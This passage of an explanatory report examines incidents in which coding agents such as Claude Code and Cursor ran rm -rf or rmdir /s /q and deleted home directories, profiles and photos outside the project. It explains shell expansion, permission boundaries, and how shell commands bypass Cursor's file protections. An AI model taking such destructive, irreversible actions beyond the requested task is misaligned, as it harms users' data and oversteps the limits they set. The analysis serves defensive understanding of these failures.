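# Coding agents that run recursive delete commands outside the project directory

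## How a coding agent comes to delete files

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and rewrites source code on the user's computer, builds the program and runs its tests. Some of this work involves deleting things, usually a folder that nobody needs. In the cases this report covers, the command also deleted documents, photographs or unrelated projects outside the project directory (the folder the user meant the agent to work in).

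Users have posted accounts of such deletions by Claude Code, Cursor and similar tools since May 2025, and new accounts were still appearing in autumn 2026. Docker, a software company that sells an isolated environment for running agents, has collected several from October 2025 to early 2026. Claude Code users reported losing their files in October on Ubuntu Linux running inside Windows, and in December on a Mac; a GitHub report from November describes a third such loss. Early in 2026, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, deleted a folder of family photographs. On Cursor's forum, in the thread *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, a user described losing most of a Windows user profile after asking the agent to remove one subfolder. Users had given the agents everyday tasks, mostly tidying up.

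### From request to disk

As an example in which nothing goes wrong, suppose the Linux user ana keeps a project in /home/ana/shop and asks the agent to remove the old build folder.

A language model produces text and cannot read or change files on its own. As Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains, the program around the model supplies tools for reading files, editing them, and running commands. To run a command, the model writes a short request that names the tool and contains a line such as `rm -rf build`, but writing the request does not change any files.

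The agent program then decides whether to run the command and whether to ask first, based on the permission mode, which sets which commands can run without approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user sees the command and answers yes or no. In auto mode, now the default in the terminal, a separate classifier model reviews most actions instead. The program enforces its permission rules regardless of what the model writes, while Anthropic notes that instructions to the model only affect what it tries to do. Anthropic's documentation contradicts Docker's claim that an agent has no separate step where a human approves a command. Docker also contradicts this claim a little further on, where it says that Claude Code asks for confirmation unless the user has turned the prompts off.

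Once the program has cleared the line, it passes the line to a shell (Bash, zsh, PowerShell or cmd.exe), which interprets text and runs the commands in it. The shell splits the line into words, replaces any tildes, variables and wildcards with actual paths, and starts the delete program `rm` with the remaining words as arguments. This line has nothing to replace, but `build` is a relative path, so its meaning depends on the working directory, the folder from which the shell currently resolves relative paths. If the working directory is /home/ana/shop, the target is /home/ana/shop/build. If an earlier command had moved the shell to another folder, the same line would target `build` in that folder instead.

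`rm` now goes through the folder and calls the operating system to remove each entry. The operating system checks whether the account running `rm` has permission to do this. Ana started the agent, which started the shell, which started `rm`, and each program inherited her account from the one before, so the model's commands run with the same permissions as commands she types herself. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." In Manual mode, Claude Code requires approval before its file-editing tools change files outside the folder where the session started, but Anthropic warns that a Bash command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

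Account permissions give poor protection against this kind of accident, because they exist to stop users from changing the operating system or each other's files. They don't stop a user's own files from being deleted, and those are harder to replace than system files, which can be reinstalled. In the October 2025 report in Docker's collection, the user said that the logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as /bin and /etc, while all of the user's own files were gone.

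In the last step, the agent returns the command's result to the model, which reads it before writing the next command. When `rm` succeeds, it normally prints nothing and returns exit code 0. The model therefore gets the same result whether it deleted the right folder or the wrong one, and sees no sign of a mistake unless it inspects the disk or a later command fails.

### What the letters mean, and the Windows equivalents

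By default, `rm` removes files but not folders. According to GNU's *rm*, the manual for the version on most Linux systems, the `-r` (recursive) option removes the named folders and everything in them. With the `-f` (force) option, `rm` never prompts and ignores names that do not exist. The two options can be combined in either order, as `rm -rf` or `rm -fr`.

The `-f` ("force") option stops `rm` from prompting for confirmation before it removes a write-protected file, as it otherwise would for a person at a terminal. The option grants no extra permissions. On Linux and macOS, permission to delete a file comes mainly from the folder that contains it, so users can delete write-protected files in their own folders. The option may also make less difference for an agent than for a person, because `rm` skips this prompt anyway when its input does not come from a terminal.

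`rm` refuses to recursively remove `/`, the root of the file system, unless the user overrides the default. It also rejects `.` and `..`, the names for the current folder and its parent. But it treats a home directory like any other folder, so it won't refuse a command that names one at the end of a list of build folders.

Windows has two common equivalents, one for each of its shells.

| Shell | Command | Removes everything below | Suppresses questions |
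|---|---|---|---|
| Bash, zsh | `rm -rf build` | `-r` | `-f` |
| cmd.exe | `rmdir /s /q build` (or `rd`) | `/s` | `/q` |
| PowerShell | `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force build` | `-Recurse` | `-Recurse`, for a folder with contents |

Microsoft warns that the cmd.exe version, when run with `/q`, deletes the whole tree without confirmation, and advises users to move or back up important files first. A path that begins with a backslash starts at the root of the drive, whatever the working directory. In PowerShell, according to Microsoft's *Remove-Item*, the command asks for confirmation when a folder has contents and the user has left out `-Recurse`. `-Force` also deletes hidden and read-only items but, like `-f`, cannot override security restrictions.

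On Windows, PowerShell accepts `rm` as another name for `Remove-Item`, but it does not accept `-rf`. Jessitron's *PowerShell for `rm -rf`* (2020) shows the resulting error message, that no parameter matches the name "rf". The error is harmless in itself, but it gives the model a reason to rewrite the command, and each rewrite is another chance to get the path wrong. The Cursor user described such a sequence, in which the agent tried `Remove-Item` first and then, if a file was in use, ran `rmdir /s /q` through cmd.exe. According to the user, the second command did the damage.

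### Why agents delete so often

Software projects produce many disposable files. Compilers write their output to a build folder, and when old output interferes with new output, programmers usually delete the folder and build again. Package managers, which download other people's code for a project, can leave a half-filled folder when an installation fails, so programmers delete it and reinstall. Tests leave temporary files and sample databases. All of this can be recreated from the source code, so programmers delete it with `rm -rf` without much thought, and the text that language models learn from contains many examples.

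A coding agent has more occasions to delete files than a person doing the same job by hand. Anthropic describes Claude Code as working in a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, with dozens of actions chained together. If a build fails during that loop, the agent may run a clean-up command even if the user never mentioned deleting anything. In Claude Code's Accept Edits mode, `rm` runs without a prompt on paths in the working directory, as do `mkdir` and `touch`, which create folders and files. Users also ask for deletions. The December 2025 loss began with a request to clean up an old repository, and the Cursor loss began with a request to undo a recent change.

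Recursive delete commands could remove files outside the intended directory before coding agents existed. GNU describes an accident in which someone attaches /home, the folder that holds users' home directories, inside a disposable build folder for convenience. The person forgets to detach it and runs `rm -rf` on the build folder, which also deletes everything under /home. The `--one-file-system` option of `rm` guards against this, but only if /home is on a different file system from the build folder.

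### Why the files are hard to get back

The commands `rm -rf` and `rmdir /s /q` remove a folder from the file system immediately, whereas dragging it to the Trash on a Mac or the Recycle Bin on Windows only moves it.

The agent's own undo feature does not help either. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them, and the user can rewind to an earlier state, but this only restores changes made with the file-editing tools, not changes made by Bash commands. Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, written for developers who build their own agents, adds that rewinding does not bring back deleted directories. Claude Code also keeps its session transcripts in a folder inside the home directory, so a deletion that empties the home directory can destroy the record of the command that caused it.

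Programmers often rely on Git, which stores a project's history so that earlier versions can be recovered. Git keeps that history in a folder named .git, normally inside the project. If the agent deletes some of the project's files but not .git, Git can restore those it had recorded. If the agent deletes the whole project, it deletes .git too, as the Cursor user reported. A copy on a remote server survives, but it contains only the changes the user had already sent there.

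When a file is deleted, the file system removes the entry that points to its data and marks the space as free, but does not overwrite the data. On a traditional hard disk, the data stay in place until something else is written over them, and recovery software works by finding them. The GNU manual warns people with secrets that the contents of a removed file are usually recoverable. The Linux manual page *rm(1)* says only that some of the contents might be recoverable, given enough expertise or time.

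Solid-state drives complicate the recovery of deleted files. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *Does that SSD Trim, and why is it important?* (2025), such a drive must erase a block of memory before it can write there again, and erasing is slow. The operating system therefore sends a TRIM command listing the space no longer in use, so that the drive can erase it in advance. The drive then disconnects those addresses from the stored data. According to Rossmann's *What TRIM Does and Why Deleted SSD Data Disappears* (2026), some drives advertise a feature that makes any later attempt to read those addresses return zeros, so ordinary recovery software finds nothing.

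Docker concludes that recovery is impossible because drives with TRIM "zero freed blocks at the controller level", so even forensic tools recover nothing. Cursor's staff, however, told their user that `rmdir` does not overwrite the space right away, and advised them to stop writing to the disk and try recovery tools. They did not mention TRIM. Neither Docker, which has a product to sell, nor Cursor, which was answering an unhappy customer, offered a test to support its claim.

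In *SSD Forensic*, Hadi, Khan and Harris (2023) ran a test on old equipment. They copied files to 64-gigabyte drives under Windows 7 with TRIM on, deleted them, and looked for them after one minute, one hour and twelve hours. They counted a file as intact only if it matched the original exactly. On a Micron drive, none of 115 files were recovered intact; nearly all still had their names and sizes but were corrupt. On a SanDisk drive, 16 of 70 files under 100 megabytes were recovered intact, as were 22 of 30 between 100 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, and 8 of 10 between 2 and 5 gigabytes. Those figures may be somewhat high, because the paper lists both Shift+Delete and the plain Delete key as methods without separating them in these results, and plain Delete on Windows normally just moves a file to the Recycle Bin. Still, two drives of the same size behaved very differently under the same system,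 which is hard to reconcile with Docker's blanket statement.

Systems also differ in when they trim. Fedora's *Storage* describes a job that sends TRIM once a week. Debian supplies the same job but leaves it switched off. For the Linux file system Btrfs, *Trim/discard* advises against trimming as soon as files are deleted because it can slow the disk badly. On a machine that trims weekly, deleted data could survive for days if nothing overwrites it.

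Docker's claim best fits the machine it was about. All of Apple's internal solid-state drives trim reliably, according to The Eclectic Light Company, so the owner of a wiped Mac should expect to recover little or nothing from the drive itself. External drives with the older SATA connection generally do not trim by default on a Mac, so the chances of recovery are better. Stopping use of the disk is sound advice for anyone attempting a recovery, but it may not be enough. Hadi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a drive kept clearing deleted data on its own whenever it had power, even when connected through a device that blocked all writing from outside.

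A copy stored elsewhere offers a much better chance of recovery, but even that can fail. The owner of the family photographs got them back because iCloud, Apple's online storage, keeps deleted files for 30 days. The Cursor user tried the recycle bin in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, and then Windows System Restore, but neither recovered the lost data.

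## What counts as outside the project directory

Whether a delete is "outside" depends on which folder is used as the reference. It could be the folder the user opened in the tool (Cursor calls this the workspace), the shell's working directory, or the project directory the user has in mind, which the tool may have no record of. These are usually the same, because people open a project and then talk about it. When they differ, a delete can be inside one and outside another.

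### Three boundaries in one folder tree

Suppose ana has moved her shop project into a folder with her other work:

```
/home/ana
├── photos
└── work
    ├── shop
    │   ├── build
    │   └── src
    └── thesis
        └── build
```

She opens the agent on /home/ana/work, because she switches between projects all day, and asks it to clean up shop.

| Shell's working directory | Command | Folder deleted | In the opened folder? | In the working directory? | In shop? |
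|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work/shop | `rm -rf build` | work/shop/build | yes | yes | yes |
| work/shop/src | `rm -rf ../build` | work/shop/build | yes | no | yes |
| work/thesis | `rm -rf build` | work/thesis/build | yes | yes | no |
| work/shop | `rm -rf ../thesis` | work/thesis | yes | no | no |
| work/shop | `rm -rf ../../photos` | photos | no | no | no |

A program that checks whether each target is inside the opened folder would flag only the last command, although two others also delete things ana never mentioned. One of those two, run from work/thesis, has the same text as the harmless first command. The working directory is no better as a limit, because a legitimate delete can target something outside it, such as `../build`.

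The opposite mismatch is also possible. If ana had opened the agent on shop/src, deleting shop/build would be exactly what she asked for, but it would affect files outside the opened folder.

A program can look up the opened folder and the working directory, but it has to infer the intended folder from the request, and some requests are vague. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*, a user said they had asked the agent to delete what it had installed during the chat, "or delete all", and then lost personal files and programs. Another forum member was confused about what the user was asking for but thought that no reading of it justified deleting user folders.

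### How Claude Code and Cursor define "inside"

Claude Code starts in the folder where the user launched it. Anthropic calls this the session's "primary working directory", which is different from the shell's working directory. The user can move the session with the `/cd` command, which the model cannot call, and can add other folders with `--add-dir` or in a settings file. Claude Code treats all of these folders as inside the project directory.

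This boundary mostly determines when Claude Code asks the user for approval. Its file tools can read inside the boundary without a prompt. In Accept Edits mode, file edits, `rm` and PowerShell's `Remove-Item` also run there without a prompt, but a target outside triggers one. A standing rule that allows `rm` does not always prevent that prompt. In Anthropic's example for Manual mode, a user working in /Volumes/USB/project must still approve deleting /Volumes/USB/other. Two optional settings make the file tools refuse outside paths in every permission mode.

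Claude Code uses a wider boundary for some permissions than for file access. If the launch folder is in a Git repository, the user's decision to trust the folder normally covers the whole repository, and so does a saved approval for a Bash command.

Claude Code also gives `rm` and `rmdir` special handling on "critical paths", which include the file system root, the folders directly below it, the home directory, and the launch folder with all its parents. For ana, these include `/home/ana/work`, but not `thesis` or `photos`.

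In auto mode, the classifier by default allows file operations in the launch folder but blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. Because the second rule doesn't depend on where the files are, it could stop the deletion of ana's thesis if the classifier recognised what the command would do. A test against the opened folder would allow that deletion.

Cursor uses the workspace as its boundary. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, agents can change workspace files without approval, except for configuration files. Terminal commands need approval by default, but users can relax that rule. A June 2026 copy of Cursor's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026) describes Auto-review, a mode that runs most commands in a sandbox with write access to the workspace. A command that has to write elsewhere, such as a delete outside the workspace, cannot run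 in that sandbox, so Cursor sends it to a classifier, which may allow it.

### What Cursor's file protections cover

Cursor's External-File Protection and File-Deletion Protection settings cover less than their names suggest. In the thread about the twice-deleted files, Cursor's staff explained that both apply only to deletes made through Cursor's built-in tools. Commands such as `rmdir /s /q` and `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force` run directly in the shell and can bypass them. In *Critical incident*, a thread about an agent that left its repository and deleted a Documents folder, staff said the same of External-File Protection and added that `rm` and `git clean -fdx` can also bypass it. Staff had already told a user this in *An option to prevent cursor being allowed to delete at random*, a thread that contains a screenshot from September 2025.

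Staff statements are consistent about terminal commands but not about the delete tool. In the 2025 thread, staff said that External-File Protection covered the tool. In *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?*, a Linux user running a version built in March 2026 showed the agent's file tool deleting a file outside the workspace without a prompt. Staff confirmed that this was a bug. Cursor checked External-File Protection before writing files outside the workspace but not before deleting them. In the meantime, staff suggested File-Deletion Protection, which asks before the file tool deletes any file. Cursor later fixed the bug.

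That fix closed a gap only in the file tool, so a user could turn on both protections and still lose a folder to `rm -rf`.

### Hard cases

A Cursor user who had opened the root of the disk, `/`, as a workspace complained in *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous* that the agent had shell access to every file on the computer. The user was objecting to the default settings and did not report losing anything. A member of Cursor's staff answered that the sandbox boundary is the workspace, so confinement "doesn't mean much" when the workspace is the entire file system. The user replied that some companies keep all their code in a single repository, and asked how many times a day an engineer should have to switch workspaces. Opening `/` is still a poor choice, but even a sensible workspace, such as a company-wide repository, can be far larger than the task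 at hand.

Opening the tool on a home directory causes nearly the same problem. As a partial precaution, Claude Code keeps the user's trust in that folder only for the current session. Its list of critical paths would catch `rm -rf ~`, but `/home/ana/photos` would count as an ordinary subfolder inside the boundary.

When a repository's parent folder holds other work, whether that work counts as outside the project directory depends on which folder the user opens. Suppose Ana's `work` folder contains her thesis and the `shop` repository. Her thesis is outside if she opens `shop` but inside if she opens `work`. In the second case, checking whether a path is in the opened folder doesn't distinguish her thesis from disposable project files.

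Temporary folders such as /tmp belong to no project, yet programs working on a project constantly write there. Cursor's sandbox makes /tmp writable by default, even though it is outside the workspace. On Linux, the usual settings for /tmp stop users from deleting each other's files, but they don't stop two agents running under the same account from doing so. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted to clear agents' leftovers from /tmp, and that the main difficulty was sparing files still in use. By default, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks deletes that select files in shared temporary folders by wildcard or by age, but this rule does not cover a delete that names a specific path.

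A path containing `..` may or may not lead outside the project, so the program has to work out where it leads. If the project is work/shop, `../build` refers to shop/build when run from shop/src, but to work/build, outside the project, when run from shop. Banning `..` would block many legitimate commands and would not catch a full path such as /home/ana/photos.

### How a program tests whether a path is inside a folder

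The obvious method, checking whether the target's path begins with the same characters as the project's path, can mistake an outside folder for one inside the project. If the project is `/project`, both `/project/build` and `/project-backup` pass the check, although `/project-backup` is a separate folder next to the project. The check compares characters, but a file system divides paths into segments at the slashes and treats `project` and `project-backup` as different segments.

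Requiring the target to begin with `/project/`, including the final slash, corrects this error but leaves others. In the table below, `old` is a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another path) to `/photos/2019`.

| Target | Begins with `/project` | Begins with `/project/` | Actual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| /project/build | yes | yes | inside |
| /project-backup | yes | no | outside |
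| /project/../photos | yes | yes | outside, in /photos |
| /project/old/june | yes | yes | outside, in /photos/2019/june |

To get the last two right, a program has to resolve the path by working out every `..` and following every link to the real location. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a developer's essay on limiting the damage from AI-generated commands, includes a function that does this before a deletion. The function resolves the project folder and stops if it does not exist. It also refuses the disk root or the home directory as a project folder, since almost any target would then count as inside the project. It then resolves the target and rejects it if it is the project folder itself. Otherwise, it computes the relative path from the project to the target. For `/project-backup` this is `../project-backup`, and because the first segment is `..`, the target is outside. The function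 has to compare the whole segment, because a file inside the project may be called `..cache`.

According to the essay, each of these details was wrong in some earlier version, and the function still mishandles one case. It removes `..` from the path text before it follows links. Given /project/old/../2020, where `old` links to /photos/2019, it cancels `old` against `..`, gets /project/2020 and approves the delete. The operating system follows the link first, goes up from /photos/2019 to /photos, and deletes /photos/2020. A correct test has to process the path segments in the same order as the operating system.

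A folder can also have several names. Anthropic says Claude Code's critical-path check treats spellings such as `\\?\C:\` and `\\localhost\C$` as `C:\`. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, and before Claude Code 2.1.268 a rule denying access to `/etc` did not apply to `/private/etc`. Claude Code now follows symbolic links, and junctions on Windows, when it checks permissions for a file path. An allow rule applies only if both the requested path and its real location match the rule.

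The essay acknowledges that even a correct test has limits. Another program can replace a folder with a link between the check and the deletion. Claude Code's file tools guard against this by confirming that a file's path still leads to the approved location when they open it. The result also depends on which folder the test is given as the project. If that folder is /home/ana/work, deleting the thesis passes the test. And because the test checks only location, it can allow the deletion of a folder inside the project that the user needs.

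### A profile directory taken for a backup

In August 2026, a Reddit user reported asking Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, to make a backup on a Windows computer. According to the post, quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model created the backup in the wrong directory, ran `rm -rf` on "my entire drive", and then replied, "Sorry, typo."

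Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders!*, read the command `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` from the user's screenshots and noted that harih is the account name. The target was therefore the user's profile directory, the Windows equivalent of a home directory, and the rest of the drive was unaffected. The path format suggests a Unix-style shell such as Git Bash, which writes `C:\Users\harih` as `/c/Users/harih`.

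Both outlets attribute the deletion to a mistaken belief, but they differ on what the model expected. Tom's Hardware says it expected a path beginning with `C:\Users\` and mistook the Unix-style path for a temporary backup. Rocky says it expected a Unix home directory such as `/home/user` and concluded that anything else must be temporary. Neither outlet cites a log of the model's reasoning, so both accounts are conjecture.

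The path is the complete, correct name of a real folder, which a random slip would be unlikely to produce. But the model could have meant to delete a backup folder inside the profile and left off the last part of the path, which would fit its apology, "Sorry, typo". The apology is weak evidence on its own, because a model generates the explanation of its mistake afterward and may not describe the actual cause.

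Another possibility, which neither outlet raises, is that the model was trying to remove a misplaced backup but used a path that Git Bash interpreted differently. Many Windows programs, including the Windows version of Python, interpret `/c/Users/harih` as `C:\c\Users\harih`. A backup script containing that path would create a stray folder there, and the model might then try to remove it using the same path. In Git Bash, however, that path refers to the real profile.

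The account suggests a wrong belief about the folder more than a mistyped path, but the published evidence does not rule out a path cut short. It is also a single, unverified account, as The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, pointed out at the time. The loss of the family photographs is a clearer example of a wrong belief. According to a screenshot that Futurism quotes, Claude told the owner that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder".

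## How the shell expands the paths in a delete command

In the August 2026 backup case, the command gave the profile directory's full path. In other cases, the command contained a symbol or variable that the shell replaced with a path just before running `rm`. A command that seems to affect only one project can therefore delete a home directory.

### The order of expansion

Bash, the usual shell on Linux, first splits the line into words, mainly at spaces. It then rewrites the words in a fixed order, which GNU's *Shell Expansions*, part of the Bash manual, sets out:

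1. Brace expansion turns `{build,dist}` into two words, `build` and `dist`.
2. From left to right, Bash replaces a tilde at the start of a word with the home directory and variables with their values, does any arithmetic, and replaces `$(...)` with the output of the command inside the brackets.
3. Word splitting breaks the results of step 2 into separate words wherever they contain spaces, unless they are in double quotes.
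4. Filename expansion replaces a pattern such as `*.log` with the names of the files that match it.
5. Quote removal deletes the quotation marks that the line originally contained.

Suppose ana's shell is in `/home/ana/work/shop`, and the variable `OUT` holds `/home/ana/work/shop/out`, a folder containing two log files. The agent runs `rm -rf ~/work/shop/{build,dist} "$OUT"/*.log`.

| After this step | The line has become |
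|---|---|
| Brace expansion | `rm -rf ~/work/shop/build ~/work/shop/dist "$OUT"/*.log` |
| Tilde and variable expansion | `rm -rf /home/ana/work/shop/build /home/ana/work/shop/dist "/home/ana/work/shop/out"/*.log` |
| Word splitting | (no change) |
| Filename expansion and quote removal | `rm -rf /home/ana/work/shop/build /home/ana/work/shop/dist /home/ana/work/shop/out/a.log /home/ana/work/shop/out/b.log` |

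The model wrote two targets on the line, but `rm` receives four. With a few exceptions, only brace expansion, word splitting and filename expansion can increase the number of words. Bash Hackers' *Expansions and substitutions* explains that the program receives only the finished text, without the variables or quotation marks. `rm` therefore cannot detect whether a path was written with a tilde, with a variable or in full, so it cannot check one form more strictly than another.

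Double quotes stop brace expansion, tilde expansion, word splitting and filename expansion, but Bash still replaces variables and `$(...)` inside them. Single quotes stop all of these expansions and replacements. A backslash does the same for only the next character. In the next table, the variable `NAME` holds `old build`, which contains a space.

| Written | Paths that `rm` receives |
|---|---|
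| `rm -rf ~/$NAME` | `/home/ana/old` and `build` |
| `rm -rf ~/"$NAME"` | `/home/ana/old build` |
| `rm -rf "~/$NAME"` | `~/old build` |
| `rm -rf '~/$NAME'` | `~/$NAME` |

Only the second line deletes the folder `old build` in ana's home directory. The last two lines give `rm` a relative path that starts with a folder called `~`, which normally doesn't exist.

Zsh, the default shell on Macs, treats these examples the same way except for the first. It does not normally split the value of an unquoted variable, so `rm` would receive `/home/ana/old build` as one path. Windows shells have their own quoting rules.

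### A stray tilde

In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository and lost most of the files on a Mac. The post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, survives in a copy under the same title. The user had given the log to Claude, which picked out this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the same command on his website on 9 December. Had ana's agent run it, the shell would have changed only the last word:

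`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ /home/ana/`

The first three paths are relative, so they lead to folders in the repository. The fourth uses a tilde, which the shell expands to the full path of the home directory, whatever the working directory is. The working directory does not limit a command that is given a full path. In a copy of the Hacker News discussion at frontpage, a commenter observed that many people on Reddit, including some who mocked the user, seemed to think it limits what any command can delete.

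The user's losses are consistent with the command. The desktop was empty, and the Keychain (the Mac's store of passwords) and Claude Code's login details were gone. The session ended with an error message that the current working directory had been deleted, which suggests that the repository was inside the home directory and was deleted with it. The user said the agent was running in bypass mode.

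The space before the tilde caused the damage by making the tilde a separate target for `rm -rf`. If the model had written `plan/~/`, the shell would not have expanded the tilde, because it would not have been at the start of a word. Docker describes the incident as one of a "trailing slash", but the slash made no difference, since `~` and `~/` both expand to the home directory and `rm -rf` removes its contents either way.

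Nobody has established why the model added the tilde. Docker offers three guesses: the model treated the home directory as part of the clean-up, used `~/` as a meaningless separator, or copied a pattern from its training data. The model may also have copied the name from a directory listing. All four targets end in a slash, as folder names do in some listings, and if the repository contained a folder literally called `~`, such a listing would have shown it as `~/`, next to `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`. None of the published accounts mentions such a folder, so this is also a guess, but agents do create them.

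Cursor users have reported the same expansion. *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, posted by fegome90-cmd in August 2025, described the loss of personal documents and configuration files on a Mac with no Time Machine backup. The user had not typed the command and thought the AI had suggested or inserted it during troubleshooting.

### A folder named "~"

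A tilde is a legal character in a file name, and a folder can have it as its whole name. Such folders usually appear by mistake, when a program receives a path with a tilde that no shell has expanded. *Shell expansion*, a chapter of a Bash tutorial, explains that the tilde has its special meaning only if it begins the word and has no quotes around it. Each of these lines breaks that condition and creates a folder called `~` in ana's project, with `cache` inside it:

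| Written | What the shell passes on | Why the tilde stays |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir -p "~/cache"` | `~/cache` | It is in quotes |
| `DIR="~/cache"; mkdir -p $DIR` | `~/cache` | It comes from a variable's value, after tilde expansion has looked at the word |
| `python3 -c 'import os; os.makedirs("~/cache")'` | the Python code, unchanged | Python takes the tilde as an ordinary character |

The third route matters for agents because they write a lot of Python and JavaScript, where `~` in a path does not always expand to the home directory as it does in the shell. The command succeeds and prints nothing, but it creates a folder named `~` in the project. Later the agent lists the project, finds the folder, and tries to remove it.

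| Written | After expansion | What `rm` deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~` | `rm -rf /home/ana` | the home directory |
| `rm -rf ./~` | `rm -rf ./~` | the stray folder |
| `rm -rf "~"` | `rm -rf ~` | the stray folder |
| `rm -rf /home/ana/work/shop/~` | `rm -rf /home/ana/work/shop/~` | the stray folder |

If the stray folder were outside the home directory, the first command would not delete it. `./~` is safe because the word begins with a dot, so the shell doesn't expand the tilde. GNU recommends the same prefix for files whose names begin with a hyphen, which `rm` would otherwise treat as options. If the working directory is wrong, `rm -rf ./~` usually deletes nothing.

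Claude Code issue 12637, which a user filed on GitHub on 28 November 2025, describes an accident caused by shell expansion. According to Docker, Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When the agent later tried to delete the folder, it ran `rm -rf ~` without quotes around the tilde, and the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the user's home directory before `rm` started. Docker reports that the outcome was as destructive as in the other cases, but doesn't say which command created the folder or how much the user lost.

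The model had chosen the right folder and copied its name correctly, but a name that is correct in a directory listing can mean something else in a command. Docker calls the issue a "shell-glob expansion bug", but the command contained no glob (a wildcard pattern), and the shell had no bug.

### An unset variable before a slash and a wildcard

Scripts often keep a folder's path in a variable and delete the folder's contents with a wildcard. Suppose ana's agent writes `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` to empty the out folder without deleting the folder itself.

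| Value of `OUT` | After variable expansion | After filename expansion |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/work/shop/out` | `rm -rf "/home/ana/work/shop/out"/*` | `rm -rf /home/ana/work/shop/out/a.log /home/ana/work/shop/out/b.log` |
| none | `rm -rf ""/*` | `rm -rf /bin /boot /etc /home /media …` |

By default, Bash replaces a variable that has no value with empty text and still runs the command. This leaves only the slash and the wildcard, which together match nearly everything in the root directory. The quotation marks don't help, because they only stop Bash from splitting a value, and here there is no value. Ana's account doesn't have permission to delete /bin, but it can delete everything of hers under /home.

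People made this error long before coding agents existed. In January 2015, the Linux version of Steam, Valve's games shop, included a script called steam.sh with the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* recounts that a user called keyvin opened a GitHub issue on 14 January titled "Moved ~/.local/share/steam. Ran steam. It deleted everything on system owned by user." According to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*, keyvin had moved the Steam folder, and the program would not start even after keyvin pointed it to the new location. After a crash and a restart, Steam reinstalled itself. Keyvin later noticed that files were missing, including the contents of a 3-terabyte external drive that held the backups.

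According to TechRaptor, another user, pythoneer, found an older bug report explaining that the line becomes `rm -rf "/"*` if `STEAMROOT` is empty. TechRaptor's writer also reproduced the deletion on a different version of Linux. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files on your PC* says that the affected users had moved Steam's folders or started the script with its `--reset` option. The variable itself has to be empty for the deletion to happen, so CIO is not quite right to blame a missing folder. If the folder is missing but the variable still holds its path, the pattern matches nothing, Bash passes it to `rm` unchanged, and `rm -f` ignores a name that doesn't exist.

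The deletion removed the user's own files but left the operating system intact, as in the October 2025 Claude Code loss on Ubuntu. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* notes that user files were lost on every drive attached at the time. Keyvin had most of the important ones in online storage and called the loss a huge hassle but not a disaster.

Unlike a single script, which runs in one shell, an agent program may start a new shell for each command. A variable that the model set in one command is then empty in the next. The model's earlier text still shows `OUT` with a sensible path, so a later line that uses it looks correct.

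### What rm refuses to delete

According to GNU's *Treating / specially*, `rm` refuses to delete any path that resolves to `/` unless the command includes `--no-preserve-root`. In the example in Unix Tutorial's *Preserve Root Flag for rm Command*, `rm -rf /` produces only a warning that it is dangerous to operate recursively on `/`.

This safeguard comes after expansion, so it applies to the paths that `rm` receives, not to the command as the model wrote it.

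| Written, with `OUT` empty | Paths that `rm` receives | Does `rm` refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$OUT"/` | `/` | yes |
| `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` | `/bin`, `/boot`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on | no |
| `rm -rf ~` | `/home/ana` | no |
| `rm -rf ~/*` | `/home/ana/photos`, `/home/ana/work` | no |

The second line would delete nearly the same files as the first, but none of its paths is `/`, so the safeguard does not apply. In the October 2025 case, Docker writes that the agent ran `rm -rf` "starting from root", but a plain `rm -rf /` should have stopped with the warning. The "Permission denied" messages in the log fit a wildcard such as `/*` better, although the agent could also have switched the safeguard off.

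A home directory gets no such protection by default. GNU's version has a stricter setting, `--preserve-root=all`, which rejects any argument that is on a different file system from its parent folder. That would protect a home directory only if it had its own file system. It would not have saved keyvin's backups either, because the argument expanded to `/media`, an ordinary folder, and the external drive was one level below it. With `--one-file-system`, `rm` would have skipped the drive.

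The safeguard also applies only to `rm`. AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026) repeats an account by a user called goodalexander, whose agent ran `rsync`, a program for copying folders, against `/` on a disposable test machine, with an option that deletes files from the destination if they are missing from the source. The command removed `/var` and `/etc`, and the machine needed a new operating system.

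### An unquoted path with a space

GNU illustrates the need for its safeguard with the command `rm -rf / tmp/junk`. The user meant to delete `/tmp/junk`, but the stray space creates two targets, and the first is the root directory. The safeguard blocks this command, but it doesn't block one with a stray space after the tilde in `~/work/shop/build`. `rm -rf ~ /work/shop/build` deletes ana's home directory and then looks for `/work/shop/build`, which doesn't exist. The `-f` option suppresses the error message that might have revealed the mistake.

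The space can also be part of the name. Suppose ana has copied her project to a folder called `shop backup`, next to `shop`, and asks the agent to delete the copy.

| Written | Paths that `rm` receives | What `rm` deletes |
|---|---|---|
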